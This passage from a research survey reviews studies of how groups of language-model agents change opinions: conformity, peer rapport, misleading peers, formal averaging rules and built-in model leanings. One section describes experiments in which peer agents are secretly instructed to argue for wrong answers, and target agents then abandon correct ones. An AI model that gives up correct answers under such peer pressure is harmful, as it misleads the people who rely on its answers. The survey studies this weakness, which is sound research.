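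Rapport made models follow their peers more, whether the peers were right or wrong. In the easier of two conditions where peers opposed Qwen2.5-14B, its resistance fell from 73.6% with peers who had never agreed with it before to 51.2% with peers who always had, while its utility rose only from 67.1% to 72.5%. In the harder condition, where any corrective signal was indirect, resistance fell from 67.5% to 54.0%.

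Some of this could be a sensible use of information, since a model that is usually right has reason to trust peers who have usually agreed with it. But past agreement is at best evidence that the peers are about as reliable as the model itself, and the models gave up many correct answers, so deference probably plays a large part.

The link between a model's confidence and whether it changes its answer is less clear. Confidence averaged 0.88 when models kept a correct answer and 0.58 when they corrected a wrong one. Models may be less likely to change answers they are confident in, but they also tend to be more confident in correct answers. Rapport changed the models' answers but left their confidence about the same.

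The researchers also tried to fix the problem by training models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning, or further training on example questions with the right answers, lowered resistance by 16.3 percentage points and raised utility by 6.6. The models had become more likely to adopt their peers' answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

Reinforcement learning with Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) did better. In GRPO, the model tries a question several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average. This kept resistance within a point of its original level and preserved the gain in utility. The best version rewarded only correct final answers and did not constrain the model's reasoning. Models trained this way averaged 65.6% accuracy alone and 60.7% with peers, which is still about five points lower. Models trained on questions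 without peers' answers generally lost more accuracy when peers appeared than models trained with them.

Prompting models to resist peer pressure helped only the large ones. With no special prompt, models of up to 32 billion parameters lost an average of 5.65% of their accuracy when peers were present. A prompt that encouraged them to be confident and independent increased the loss to 11.25%. The same prompt turned a loss of 3.64% into a gain of 0.12% in larger models. Asking models to reflect on their first answer made the smaller ones less robust and gave the larger ones no comparable benefit. Because an instruction to resist peer pressure can lower accuracy, it needs testing on the particular model.

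### Majorities, better arguments and longer ones

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied one agent that reads the answers and reasons of five peers before deciding. They secretly instructed from zero to all five peers to argue for a wrong answer. The questions came from a social bias test, a set of difficult exam questions and a test of choosing software tools.

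Most models stayed accurate with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy declined steadily from the first misleading peer onward, and Gemma 3 12B's fell below 10% when all five peers were misleading. Ko and colleagues found a similar weakness in a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

The collapse at three misleading peers suggests that the agents were counting answers more than weighing reasons. The experiment can't confirm this, because each misleading peer replaced one that was trying to answer correctly, so the agent lost help as the pressure on it grew. Following the majority was also not unreasonable, since the agent had no warning that some peers might be dishonest. Repeating the test with five silent peers in place of the honest ones would show how much of the damage came from pressure alone.

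To study what they call perceived expertise, Ko and colleagues changed the model that wrote the misleading arguments without telling the agent. A Qwen2.5-7B agent did worse when its three misleading peers ran on the 14-billion-parameter version instead of its own, and a 14B agent did better when its misleading peers ran on the 7B version. The agent saw no names or credentials, so only the text could have made the difference, and the result is better evidence that agents respond to the quality of an argument than that they defer to experts. But quality alone doesn't explain why, in several tasks, Qwen2.5-14B peers misled Qwen agents more than GPT-4o peers did. Ko and colleagues suggest that an argument is more persuasive when its style is similar to the agent's own.

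A single misleading peer also did more damage when its argument was longer. As the argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5-7B lost about three to four points on the social-bias questions. The 14B model lost about ten points on questions whose text contained enough facts to settle the answer, but almost none on questions whose text didn't. Longer arguments usually also make more claims, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. Padding a one-sentence argument with irrelevant text would test that effect separately.

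Ko and colleagues also told the misleading peers to emphasise their credentials, their logic or emotion. This did not lower the 7B model's scores any further and sometimes raised them slightly. But appeals to credentials and logic lowered the 14B model's accuracy on the exam questions, and all three styles lowered its score by up to seven points on social-bias questions that gave too little context to settle the answer. It seems that a more capable agent can be better at resisting a small minority and still be easier to mislead with a well-presented case.

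### Accepting and rejecting arguments in a debate

*Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025) describes LODAS, a simulated debate with no correct answer. The agents debated the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same once every part has been replaced. Some groups considered the statement that the ship is the same, and others the statement that it is different. Each of the 140 agents started with an opinion from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The program repeatedly paired two agents at random. One, the Opponent, argued for its opinion. The other, the Discussant, said whether it accepted, rejected or ignored the argument, and its opinion could move by one point. The agents ran on Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B.

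The first version of Cau and colleagues' study described the agents as agreeable and sycophantic. The researchers then ran each setting ten times and looked at how acceptance depended on the gap between the two agents' opinions. In the revised manuscript, they report that Mistral agents accepted more than 60% of arguments from Opponents who agreed with the statement more than they did, but as few as 20% from those who agreed with it less. Llama agents treated the two directions more evenly, though they too leaned towards agreement. The published article, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), concludes that agents neither accept everything nor dismiss distant opinions, which bounded confidence models predict they would ignore. They are more likely to accept than reject mainly when accepting moves them towards agreeing with the statement.

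The two versions of the statement help to explain why. Mistral groups came to agree with whichever version they were given, "the same" or "different", which no fixed view of the ship could produce. Llama groups moved towards agreement with "the same" and mild disagreement with "different", as a built-in leaning towards "the same" would produce. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) calls these two causes agreement bias and topic bias, and adds a third, a pull towards the stance of whichever agent speaks first. All three can look like persuasion in a simulation that uses only one wording and one order of speakers.

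Cau and colleagues offer another argument against sycophancy as the explanation. They simulated agents that always accept, and most of these ended at "strongly disagree", whereas the LLM agents did not. This result is puzzling, because agents should gather near the middle if they start evenly spread over the scale and always move one step towards a random partner. The simulated rule probably had an asymmetry of its own, so the acceptance rates are the stronger evidence.

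A classifier labelled 16–27% of the Opponents' statements in these debates as fallacious, depending on the setting. The most common fallacies included irrelevant points, appeals to credibility and circular reasoning. Mistral Discussants changed their opinion after 54–61% of fallacious statements, and Llama Discussants after 65–79%.

These rates alone do not show that fallacies persuade agents. Mistral agents accepted more than 60% of arguments from more agreeable Opponents in general, so they may have responded to an argument's direction and paid little attention to its logic. A fair test would give the same agent a sound and a fallacious argument for the same conclusion. Cau and colleagues cite an earlier study by Payandeh and colleagues that compared the two kinds of argument and found that GPT-4 agreed with fallacious ones 67% of the time, more often than with sound ones.

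### From one agent's curve to a group

A curve for one agent can be enough to predict what a whole group will do. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave agents a choice between two opinions, A and B. At each step the program picked one agent at random, told it the opinions of all the others and asked which opinion it supported. The agents kept no memory of earlier steps. If m is the majority margin, meaning the share for A minus the share for B, the probability of choosing A closely followed

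P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

for almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The majority force β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h is its bias towards A.

With no bias, h = 0 and the formula becomes P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]. If every agent updates once, the expected new margin (the share choosing A minus the share choosing B) is 2P(m) − 1 = tanh(βm). Near an even split, tanh(βm) is approximately βm, so each round multiplies a small margin by about β. The group therefore returns to an even split if β is below 1, while even a tiny accidental majority grows if β is above 1.

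A group split 55 to 45 has a margin of 0.1. With β = 2, an agent looking at that group chooses the majority opinion about 60% of the time, more than the majority's 55% share. Over four rounds, the expected margin rises from 0.1 to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85. It eventually settles near 0.96, where m = tanh(2m) and about 98% of the agents agree. The group can therefore become nearly unanimous without any agent following the majority every time. Updating agents one at a time, as De Marzo and colleagues did, leads to the same resting points.

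Bias changes the outcome only if it is strong enough. The resting points now satisfy m = tanh[β(m + h)]. For β above 1, a majority for the less favoured opinion can last if the size of h is below

h꜀ = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, h꜀ is about 0.27. An agent with β = 2 and h = 0.2 chooses A 69% of the time when it sees an even split. Yet if nearly everyone in a group of such agents starts with B, the group settles with about 94% still supporting B. With h = 0.3, it would move over to A.

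De Marzo and colleagues tested this prediction by starting groups with a large majority against the models' bias. The formula correctly predicted which opinion pairs would keep that majority and which would lose it. For Gemma 3 27B, such a majority can last on more than 60% of the pairs. One such pair was gender self-identification against biological sex classification. Groups of 50 agents that started evenly split always moved to self-identification, but nearly all the groups that started with 90% favouring biological sex classification kept that majority. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, groups ended up favouring renewables whatever their starting split.

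The "misalignment" in the title means that a group settles on the opposite of what it would choose if its opinions started evenly split, not that the opinion is harmful. The experiment does little to show why agents switch opinions, since a list of the others' opinions may inform an agent, put pressure on it or just give it text to repeat.

In earlier work, De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David García found a critical group size at which β falls to 1, and above which groups no longer reach consensus from an even split. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this limit to the models' trouble identifying which side is slightly ahead in a long list of opinions. The models followed a 75–25 majority every time, whatever the group size, whereas the formula with β = 1 predicts that an agent will do so only 73% of the time. A large group that cannot form a consensus from an even split might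 therefore still keep one it already has.

Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's individual bias, or create a new one. These effects depended on group size but did not grow in proportion to it, so results from a group of ten may not hold for a group of a thousand.

The formula also leaves out the agent's own previous answer. De Marzo and colleagues did not use this answer, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert included it in every prompt. When agents are reminded of it, those who currently say yes follow a different curve from those who say no, and a group can stay divided. With Gemini's thresholds for beliefs, 69% and 68%, most agents in a group split 60 to 40 would keep their answers, at least for a while. Under the formula with β = 2, a group with the same split would become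 nearly unanimous.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert asked groups of 100 agents whether their positive feeling about green energy was due to its financial benefits. The threshold for switching answers was 55% disagreement from yes to no and 95% from no to yes. When 20 agents started with "no" and everyone could see everyone else, none of the ten runs reached consensus, because the 20 faced about 80% disagreement, which was not enough to move most of them. When 20 agents started with "yes", they faced the same disagreement, and in every run the whole group agreed on "no" within about five rounds. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert describe yes to no as the harder switch in this test, but it was the easier one because its threshold was lower.

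## Where a group of agents converges and how fast

Yazici and colleagues tested the DeGroot rule's predictions of speed and endpoint separately. LLM agents came to agree about as fast as the rule predicts, but not on the opinion it predicts. The main reason seems to be the agents' built-in leaning, though it is less clear how much of that leaning comes from the model and how much from the prompts and the scoring.

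### Early signs of a leaning

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the earlier simulations of this kind. The researchers gave ten GPT-3.5 agents personas and opinions between −2 and 2 on claims known to be true or false, such as the claim that global warming is a conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and reported what it now thought. A separate model scored the report. The researchers covered 15 topics, testing each once with a true claim and once with a false one.

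The opinions began evenly spread, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. The average fell to −1.33 on false claims and rose to 0.52 on true ones, while the standard deviation fell to 0.60 and 0.66 respectively. So the agents moved towards the truth as well as towards one another, whatever their personas. Even when all ten agents started strongly convinced that global warming was a hoax, their average ended at about −1.3.

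Chuang and colleagues also asked each agent for its opinion ten times without letting it read anyone else's tweets, and the answers drifted the same way as in the discussions. The model was apparently returning to its own view in both cases, so the drift doesn't show that the agents with the facts on their side persuaded the rest.

The agents stopped converging when Chuang and colleagues told them to show confirmation bias by believing only what supported their beliefs and dismissing the rest. The final standard deviation of their opinions was 1.24 on false claims and 1.52 on true ones. Chuang and colleagues call this fragmentation and compare it to classical models in which confirmation bias splits a population. However, 1.52 is almost exactly the spread the agents started with. They seem to have mostly kept their initial disagreement, as the prompt told them to, so we can learn little from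 the result about how disagreement arises.

A group can also be biased toward one opinion on questions that have no factual answer. Cisneros-Velarde (2024) had 18 agents without personas decide whether an item should get full, partial or no funding in *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems*. The agents talked in random pairs for 90 rounds. When 16 of them initially favoured full funding for a neutral "Thing A", 93% of Llama 3 agents ended up favouring partial funding.

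Plain averaging would also produce that result, which sounds like a strong pull towards compromise. If partial funding means about half, the starting positions average 92% of the full amount, which also counts as partial. Other results from the same starting split are harder to explain by averaging. With Mistral, 96% of the agents ended up giving Thing A no funding, largely because they would not name an amount. When the item was "destructive bombs", 83% of Llama 3 agents ended up refusing to fund it.

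Where a group converges can also depend on the answer format. When agents had to pick one of the three options instead of writing freely, groups mostly reached a consensus on partial funding and no longer turned against the bombs. Cisneros-Velarde concludes that the multiple-choice format preserves the preference for compromise but removes the ethical objections.

### The network affects the speed more than the endpoint

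The twenty agents in Yazici and colleagues' networks ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and discussed eight topics, including euthanasia, vaping and Cristiano Ronaldo. In 50 discussions of Bitcoin, the standard deviation of the agents' scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1 over eighty rounds. An exponential curve fitted the decline well (R² = 0.965). Across the 315 main experiments, the average final standard deviation was 0.083, so most groups came close to a consensus.

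The DeGroot rule predicted the consensus poorly. Yazici and colleagues took the centrality-weighted average of the starting opinions in each network and compared it with the agents' final opinions. With opinions sorted into for, neutral and against, the prediction was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With only for and against, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

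This test gives little evidence of whether the DeGroot rule can tell one group from another, because the researchers drew the starting stances at random with equal chances. The average of twenty such stances is usually close to neutral, so the rule made nearly the same prediction every time. The size of the error, 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1, is more informative. It implies that the groups typically finished well to one side of neutral, and averaging cannot move a balanced group there.

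Yazici and colleagues also ran 150 discussions of Bitcoin and veganism that started with a large majority on one side. Groups that started mostly against Bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that started mostly in favour could turn against it. On veganism, the tendency was towards support. Discussions with such lopsided starts are better evidence that the topic can outweigh the starting opinions.

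The prediction of speed was much more accurate. Disagreement should halve in about 3.1 rounds when the second-largest eigenvalue λ₂ is 0.8 and in about 6.6 rounds when it is 0.9, according to the formula ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|). Yazici and colleagues measured how long the standard deviation took to halve in 110 experiments, and the average times closely matched the formula.

The formula implies that some networks converge much faster than others. Suppose each of twenty agents gives 70% of the weight to its own opinion and divides the rest equally among its neighbours. If every agent sees all the others, λ₂ is 0.68 and disagreement halves in less than two rounds. If the agents form a ring and each sees only the two beside it, λ₂ is 0.985 and halving takes about 47 rounds. An experimenter who stopped the ring after twenty rounds might report lasting disagreement even though the agents were still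 converging.

However, the match partly shows that Gemini can follow a numerical instruction about how much to listen. The prompts told self-confident agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 0.80 and told open-minded agents to give theirs 0.60, and these weights help determine λ₂. The researchers also varied the self-confident agents' weight between 0.65 and 0.90 to get a wider range of eigenvalues. In 108 experiments without stated weights, the average final disagreement was 0.165, twice as high as with them. It would be useful to know whether the halving times still follow the curve when the prompt doesn't mention weights. Sparser networks did converge more slowly, as one would expect if the links themselves matter.

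### Estimating the strength of the leaning

If the agents drift towards an opinion of their own, a rule with a term for that opinion should predict them better than one without. Probine and colleagues tested this by fitting eight rules to discussions of climate change, vaccines and gun control among thirty agents. Their fullest rule without homophily is the one with a built-in leaning from the first section, which they write as

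z(t+1) = λ_avg W z(t) + λ₀ z(0) + λ_b b

Here z(t) lists all the agents' opinions at step t, and λ_avg, λ₀ and λ_b are the weights on social averaging, stubbornness and the leaning b. Four of the eight rules are DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen, each with and without homophily. Two more add the leaning to the two Friedkin–Johnsen rules. The last two leave out the neighbours and base an agent's next opinion on its present opinion and the leaning, and one of them also includes its starting opinion.

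For each model and topic, Probine and colleagues estimated the weights from 24 discussions and used them to predict eight others. Adding the leaning to the Friedkin–Johnsen rule cut the cumulative error in predicting the group's average opinion by 81–88% for Llama 3.1 and 56–66% for Qwen3. Adding stubbornness to the DeGroot rule changed the error by less than 1%. Adding homophily reduced the error by up to 15% in rules without a leaning but made almost no difference in rules with one.

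The leaning improved predictions less consistently for Gemma 3, cutting the error by 85% on vaccines but by only about a quarter on gun control and 14% on climate change. On climate change, the prediction of the overall spread of opinions got slightly worse. The leaning slightly increased the error in the variance for every model and topic, so it helps predict where the average opinion goes but not how much disagreement remains around it. It probably pulls the predicted opinions closer together than the agents' actual opinions, which may stay apart because each agent's prompt repeats its stance.

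These are the weights Probine and colleagues estimated with the rule that includes all the terms:

| Model | Topic | Neighbours | Starting opinion | Leaning (λ_b) | Where it leans (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Climate | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 | Gun control | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 | Vaccines | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 | Climate | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
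| Llama 3.1 | Gun control | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | Vaccines | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 | Climate | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 | Gun control | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 | Vaccines | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The rest of the weight, between 0.60 and 0.70, stays on the agent's own current opinion and only makes that opinion change more slowly. Llama agents barely responded to their neighbours on any topic. On gun control, Gemma agents gave their neighbours nearly as much weight as the leaning, but on vaccines they gave them almost none.

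The Qwen3 values for climate change show how little the starting opinions count in the long run. Before rounding, λ₀ = 0.004, λ_b = 0.1996 and b = 0.5423, which leaves 0.7964 for λ_avg. If averaging preserves the group's mean opinion m, as it does when all agents are equally central, then

m(t+1) = 0.7964 m(t) + 0.004 m(0) + 0.1996 × 0.5423

The mean stops changing when m(t+1) = m(t), which gives

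m(∞) = (0.004 m(0) + 0.1082) / 0.2036 ≈ 0.532 + 0.020 m(0)

A group that starts at −0.5 ends at about 0.52, and one that starts at +0.5 ends at about 0.54. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to about 0.12 after ten steps, roughly the length of Probine and colleagues' discussions, and eventually to about 0.02.

The network can change this only slightly. In any network, each agent's final opinion under these weights is 98% b and 2% some average of the starting opinions. Centrality affects only how much each starting opinion counts toward the 2%. Even if the most central agents all started at −1, no agent would end below 0.51.

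The leaning also explains how a group could agree at the speed the DeGroot rule predicts but settle on a different opinion from the one it predicts. If agents aren't stubborn and the leaning has weight c, each round multiplies the most persistent disagreement by (1 − c)|λ₂| and the distance between the group's shared opinion and b by 1 − c. With λ₂ = 0.9 and c = 0.02, disagreement halves in 5.5 rounds instead of 6.6, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. But after eighty rounds, the starting opinions make up only 20% of the shared opinion. With c = 0.2, disagreement would halve in about two rounds, so if Yazici and colleagues' results match the predicted speed as closely as they seem to, the weight of Gemini's leaning was probably much lower than 0.2.

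The weights on neighbours are small, and including neighbours added little to predictions of the average. On climate change, adding the leaning to Friedkin–Johnsen reduced Qwen3's error by 56%. A rule with only the leaning and the agent's current opinion had an error 54% lower than Friedkin–Johnsen without the leaning, and on gun control it was the best of the eight rules. Probine and colleagues still found some weight on neighbours in every case, so there was some social influence.

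They also estimated a separate weight for every link in a fixed network. On new discussions, this lowered the error in the average by 7% for Gemma agents discussing vaccines but raised it by 24% for Llama agents discussing climate change, because the extra weights mostly fit noise. The leaning was just as important in a larger network, where including it cut the error by 88% for sixty Llama agents discussing vaccines.

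### When Friedkin–Johnsen seems to be enough

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did not find that a leaning is necessary. They report that groups of LLM agents largely follow the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. They put five agents in a group, gave each a different stance from strongly positive to strongly negative, and ran twenty rounds of discussion. They estimated the rule's weights from the sentiment of the messages. Of the five models, DeepSeek V3 followed the rule most closely, and only Mistral Large clearly departed from it.

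The topic probably accounts for much of the contrast with Probine and colleagues. In the study by He and colleagues, the agents discussed "What kind of person is Noah?", with Noah invented so that the models would have no prior knowledge to draw on. Both results can be correct, because the rule with a leaning reduces to Friedkin–Johnsen when the leaning has no weight. He and colleagues show what may happen when agents have little to lean towards, but people usually want to simulate discussions of real issues.

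Their evidence for the rule is also fairly weak. With five agents, the Friedkin–Johnsen rule has 25 adjustable numbers, and He and colleagues judged the rule by its fit to the same 95 opinion changes they had used to estimate those numbers. They did not test it on new discussions or compare it with a rule that includes a leaning. Almost any averaging rule would also look good on a group that settles early, since little change is left to predict in the later rounds.

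The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because agents in both gave their starting opinions little weight in any one round. He and colleagues estimated average stubbornness at between 0.02 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for GPT-4o mini, even though they encouraged stubbornness by keeping each agent's first message in its prompt. Probine and colleagues never found more than 0.04. Even a small amount of stubbornness can preserve some disagreement when agents have no leaning, but a leaning of 0.2 or 0.3 far outweighs it.

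Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, offer a rule that could cover both cases. They suppose that each agent has an anchor bᵢ, an internal belief that keeps pulling on its stated opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + α Σⱼ [xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)] + βᵢ [bᵢ − xᵢ(t)]

The sum runs over agent i's neighbours, α is the strength of their influence and βᵢ is the strength of the anchor. If βᵢ is zero, the formula is the DeGroot rule. If every agent's anchor is its own starting opinion, it is the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. If all agents have the same anchor, that anchor is a shared built-in leaning like the one Probine and colleagues estimated. Researchers can't observe the anchors, so they must infer them from how the opinions move.

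Pokharel and Dantu had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. The agents gave probabilities for the most likely diseases, then revised them over five rounds after reading one neighbour's answer and explanation. The probability of the correct disease moved more than 0.10 beyond the range of the starting values in 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, but in only about a quarter of runs with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. In one Llama run, it rose from 0.60 to 0.93. Neither the DeGroot model nor the Friedkin–Johnsen model allows opinions to move outside their starting range.

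Pokharel and Dantu found that the anchor rule fitted all three models best on the data used to estimate it, but it also had by far the most adjustable parameters. On new runs, it explained 44% of the variance in Llama's opinion changes, compared with about 5% for the classical rules. For Qwen3, it did no better than the classical rules (8% compared with 10%), and for gpt-oss, its predictions were worse than assuming the average change every time. The estimated anchors were about equally strong in all three models, but Llama's were far from its starting opinions, while the other two models' anchors were close to theirs.

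Pokharel and Dantu think this explains He and colleagues' result, since the Friedkin–Johnsen rule should work whenever the anchors match the starting opinions. This is plausible, but they didn't test the invented topic or the same model versions, and the good evidence for the anchor comes from only one model on one task. They acknowledge that the anchor is inferred and may not correspond to anything inside the model.

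A rise above every starting opinion doesn't require an anchor, either. Suppose two doctors consider a diagnosis 50% likely before seeing the patient, and each independently raises that to 60% afterwards. Each then has reason to become more confident on hearing the other's estimate. Their combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Agents that treat a neighbour's answer as new evidence would also become more confident, and if they count the same evidence again each round, they will become far too confident. An anchor pulls an agent in the same direction whatever its neighbours say, so showing the same agent neighbours who agree with it and neighbours who disagree would help to distinguish the two explanations.

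### Could the leaning come from the scoring or the prompts?

A term can improve predictions without describing anything in the model, and Probine and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may partly reflect prompts and measurement. All nine of their estimates of b are positive, which would also happen if agents tended to agree with any statement or if the scorer overestimated the agreement in posts.

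Random scoring errors can also look like a pull. Suppose that agents never change their minds, but a quarter of the variance in their scores is noise. An agent that happens to score high in one round will usually score closer to the average in the next. A fitted rule would then put a weight of only 0.75 on the current opinion. Because the weights must add up to 1, the other 0.25 could easily go to a constant opinion near the average, so noise may have inflated λ_b. But this noise doesn't shift a whole group's average in a consistent direction, and the leaning predicted that average well.

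The first step of each discussion is a more serious worry. Until an agent has posted, Probine and colleagues score the prompt that describes its stance, so the first change they record is from a description to a post. If posts score higher than the descriptions behind them, the rule will count that jump as a leaning, and one jump matters in a discussion of about ten steps. Estimating the weights again from posts alone would show how large the effect is.

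Errors can do more damage when the simulation feeds them back to the agents. In some designs, the program stores each opinion as a number, has a model put it into words for the other agents, and then turns the words back into a number. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that every model tested distorts opinions in its own way during this conversion. Llama shifted them all downwards, for example, while GPT models exaggerated them in both directions. In groups that followed the DeGroot rule, lopsided distortions built up into a confident consensus far from the correct one, while groups with Friedkin–Johnsen stubbornness stayed much closer to it.

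If each exchange wrongly lowers opinions by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error accumulates under pure averaging, and the group is 0.4 too low after twenty rounds. With a stubbornness of 0.3, the pull back to the starting opinions balances the error once the group is about 0.05 too low. Such an error would be hard to distinguish from a built-in leaning from the results alone. But scoring errors could not build up this way in Probine and colleagues' simulation, because the agents read the posts themselves and the scores played no part in it.

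The best answer to the scoring objection is to measure the leaning another way. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann had pairs of agents discuss 12 topics for five rounds. After each round, they asked the agents how much they agreed with a statement, averaged the possible answers weighted by the model's probabilities, and kept the question out of the agents' memory. They also asked the model for its view without giving it any opinion first. The pairs often ended up close to that view, usually after one or two rounds.

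Brockers and colleagues also tested each statement in a positive and a negated form. Negating a statement reverses the effect of a leaning on the topic but not of a general tendency to agree, so the two can be separated. The same idea can be applied to Chuang and colleagues' averages of 0.52 for true claims and −1.33 for false ones. Half the difference between them gives a leaning of about 0.9 towards the truth. Half their sum is about −0.4, so those agents also had some tendency to disagree with any claim they were given. This would help explain why a group that started by strongly denying that global warming is real only moved from −2 to −1.2.

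Among the six models that Brockers and colleagues compared, the topic leaning explained more of the opinion changes than any other single factor. Interaction tended to have the larger effect in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. These two models also changed their opinions least overall, so interaction may look important only because their biases were small. Grok was the only model whose agents did not move closer together during the discussion.

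Brockers and colleagues then changed the leaning by further training. They sorted Telegram messages about climate change into five levels of agreement and trained a separate version of Mixtral on each. The opinions the agents drifted towards shifted in line with the messages they were trained on. When told to disagree strongly that climate change is an important issue, only the version trained on strong disagreement drifted towards a negative opinion, while the models without further training did not. That training could move the leaning in this way suggests it was not only a product of the scoring. In a check on Llama, rewording the questions used to measure opinions made little difference to the estimates.

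In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measures agents' confidence in a claim without scoring text. Each agent states its confidence as a two-digit number, and Dhayalkar averages all possible numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. He recorded 73,080 responses from eight small open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. For most responses, an agent with a given confidence read a peer's confidence and then revised its own. The rest involved no peer, to show how far the model would drift by itself.

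Depending on the model, 22–68% of revised opinions fell outside the range between the agent's initial opinion and its peer's. Some of this was drift that also occurs without a peer, but 4–38% of responses left the range in the opposite direction to that drift. The smallest Qwen2.5 model raised a pair's average confidence about as much for false claims as for true ones, so it was just agreeing with the claims. Llama 3.1 8B raised confidence in true claims and lowered it in false ones. The drift towards the truth that Chuang and colleagues found is therefore not a general property of language models.

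Dhayalkar also ran groups of twelve agents for eight rounds in networks of four shapes. On false claims, Llama groups finished with an average confidence of 0.14 and Gemma 3 4B groups with 0.79. Changing the network moved a model's result by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured responses, differences in connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the final average. This is compatible with Yazici and colleagues' results on speed, since two networks can reach the same opinion after very different lengths of time.

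Starting opinions sometimes still affected the final ones. If differences in a group's starting average carried over in full to its final average, the slope relating the two would be 1. After thirty rounds in the large simulations, the slope was close to 0 for the two smallest Qwen models and for Llama, but between 0.17 and 0.49 for four others. Groups of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model drifted so slowly that their final opinions still depended heavily on their starting ones. For models like these, the length of the simulation partly determines whether the model's leaning appears to override the starting opinions.

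The objection about prompts is harder to dismiss than the one about scoring. Dhayalkar ran the large simulations with four ways of wording the peers' messages and kept everything else the same. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average final confidence was 0.30 when peers stated their views assertively and 0.61 when they hedged. Some effects of wording were too small to detect in a single exchange and became large only after thirty rounds. So the drift is real, but an estimate of b describes a model discussing a topic under a particular prompt, and it may not hold for the same model under a different one.

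## How network structure and changing ties affect agreement and polarization

Dhayalkar found that the shape of the network made little difference to a group's average opinion. But the average can be near neutral either because nobody has a strong view or because half the group is at each extreme, and the network could well affect which of these happens. Its shape should matter most when agents are linked mainly to others who already agree with them. Some researchers build networks of this kind and keep them fixed, while others let the agents choose their own ties.

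### Fixed networks with more or less homophily

*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) reused the Ship of Theseus debate but placed the agents in a network. Each group had 100 agents, all running on either Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 3 4B. Every agent started at one end of the seven-point scale, strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing that the rebuilt ship is the same ship. Those who agreed made up 50%, 30% or 10% of the group. In each of 100 rounds, every agent heard an argument from a random neighbour. The agent moved one point towards the neighbour's opinion if it accepted the argument, and one point away if it rejected it.

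The program built each network one agent at a time. Each new agent j linked to an existing agent i with a probability proportional to hᵢⱼkᵢ, where kᵢ is the number of links i had and hᵢⱼ was h if the two agents were on the same side and 1 − h if they were not. Agents link only to the other side when h = 0, regardless of side when h = 0.5, and only to their own side when h = 1.

When h is low, agents in a small minority can have more links on average than agents in the majority. If h = 0 and ten agents face ninety, every link joins one of the ten to one of the ninety. The ten therefore average nine times as many links each as the ninety, and the ninety hear only from the minority.

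Llama agents responded strongly to these differences. When the two sides were equal in size and h was 0.25 or below, they left the extremes within about twenty rounds and mostly moved to "agree" or "mildly agree". At 0.5 and 0.75, the shift was slower and varied more between runs. When only ten agents started in favour, "agree" still became the most common opinion at h = 0, where the majority could initially hear only from the minority. From 0.25 to 0.75, opinions stayed mainly negative.

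Gemma agents hardly changed their opinions, whatever the network or the size of the minority. It is unclear whether they rejected their neighbours' arguments or ignored them, because an agent already at the end of the opinion scale cannot move further from its neighbours.

At h = 1, the balanced Llama runs ended with several opinions coexisting. This is puzzling because each side started with a single opinion, and two agents with the same opinion cannot change each other under these rules, so no opinions should have changed without links between the sides. The networks probably contained a few such links, perhaps among the small set of connected agents from which each network grew. If so, those few links were enough to end the agreement within each side.

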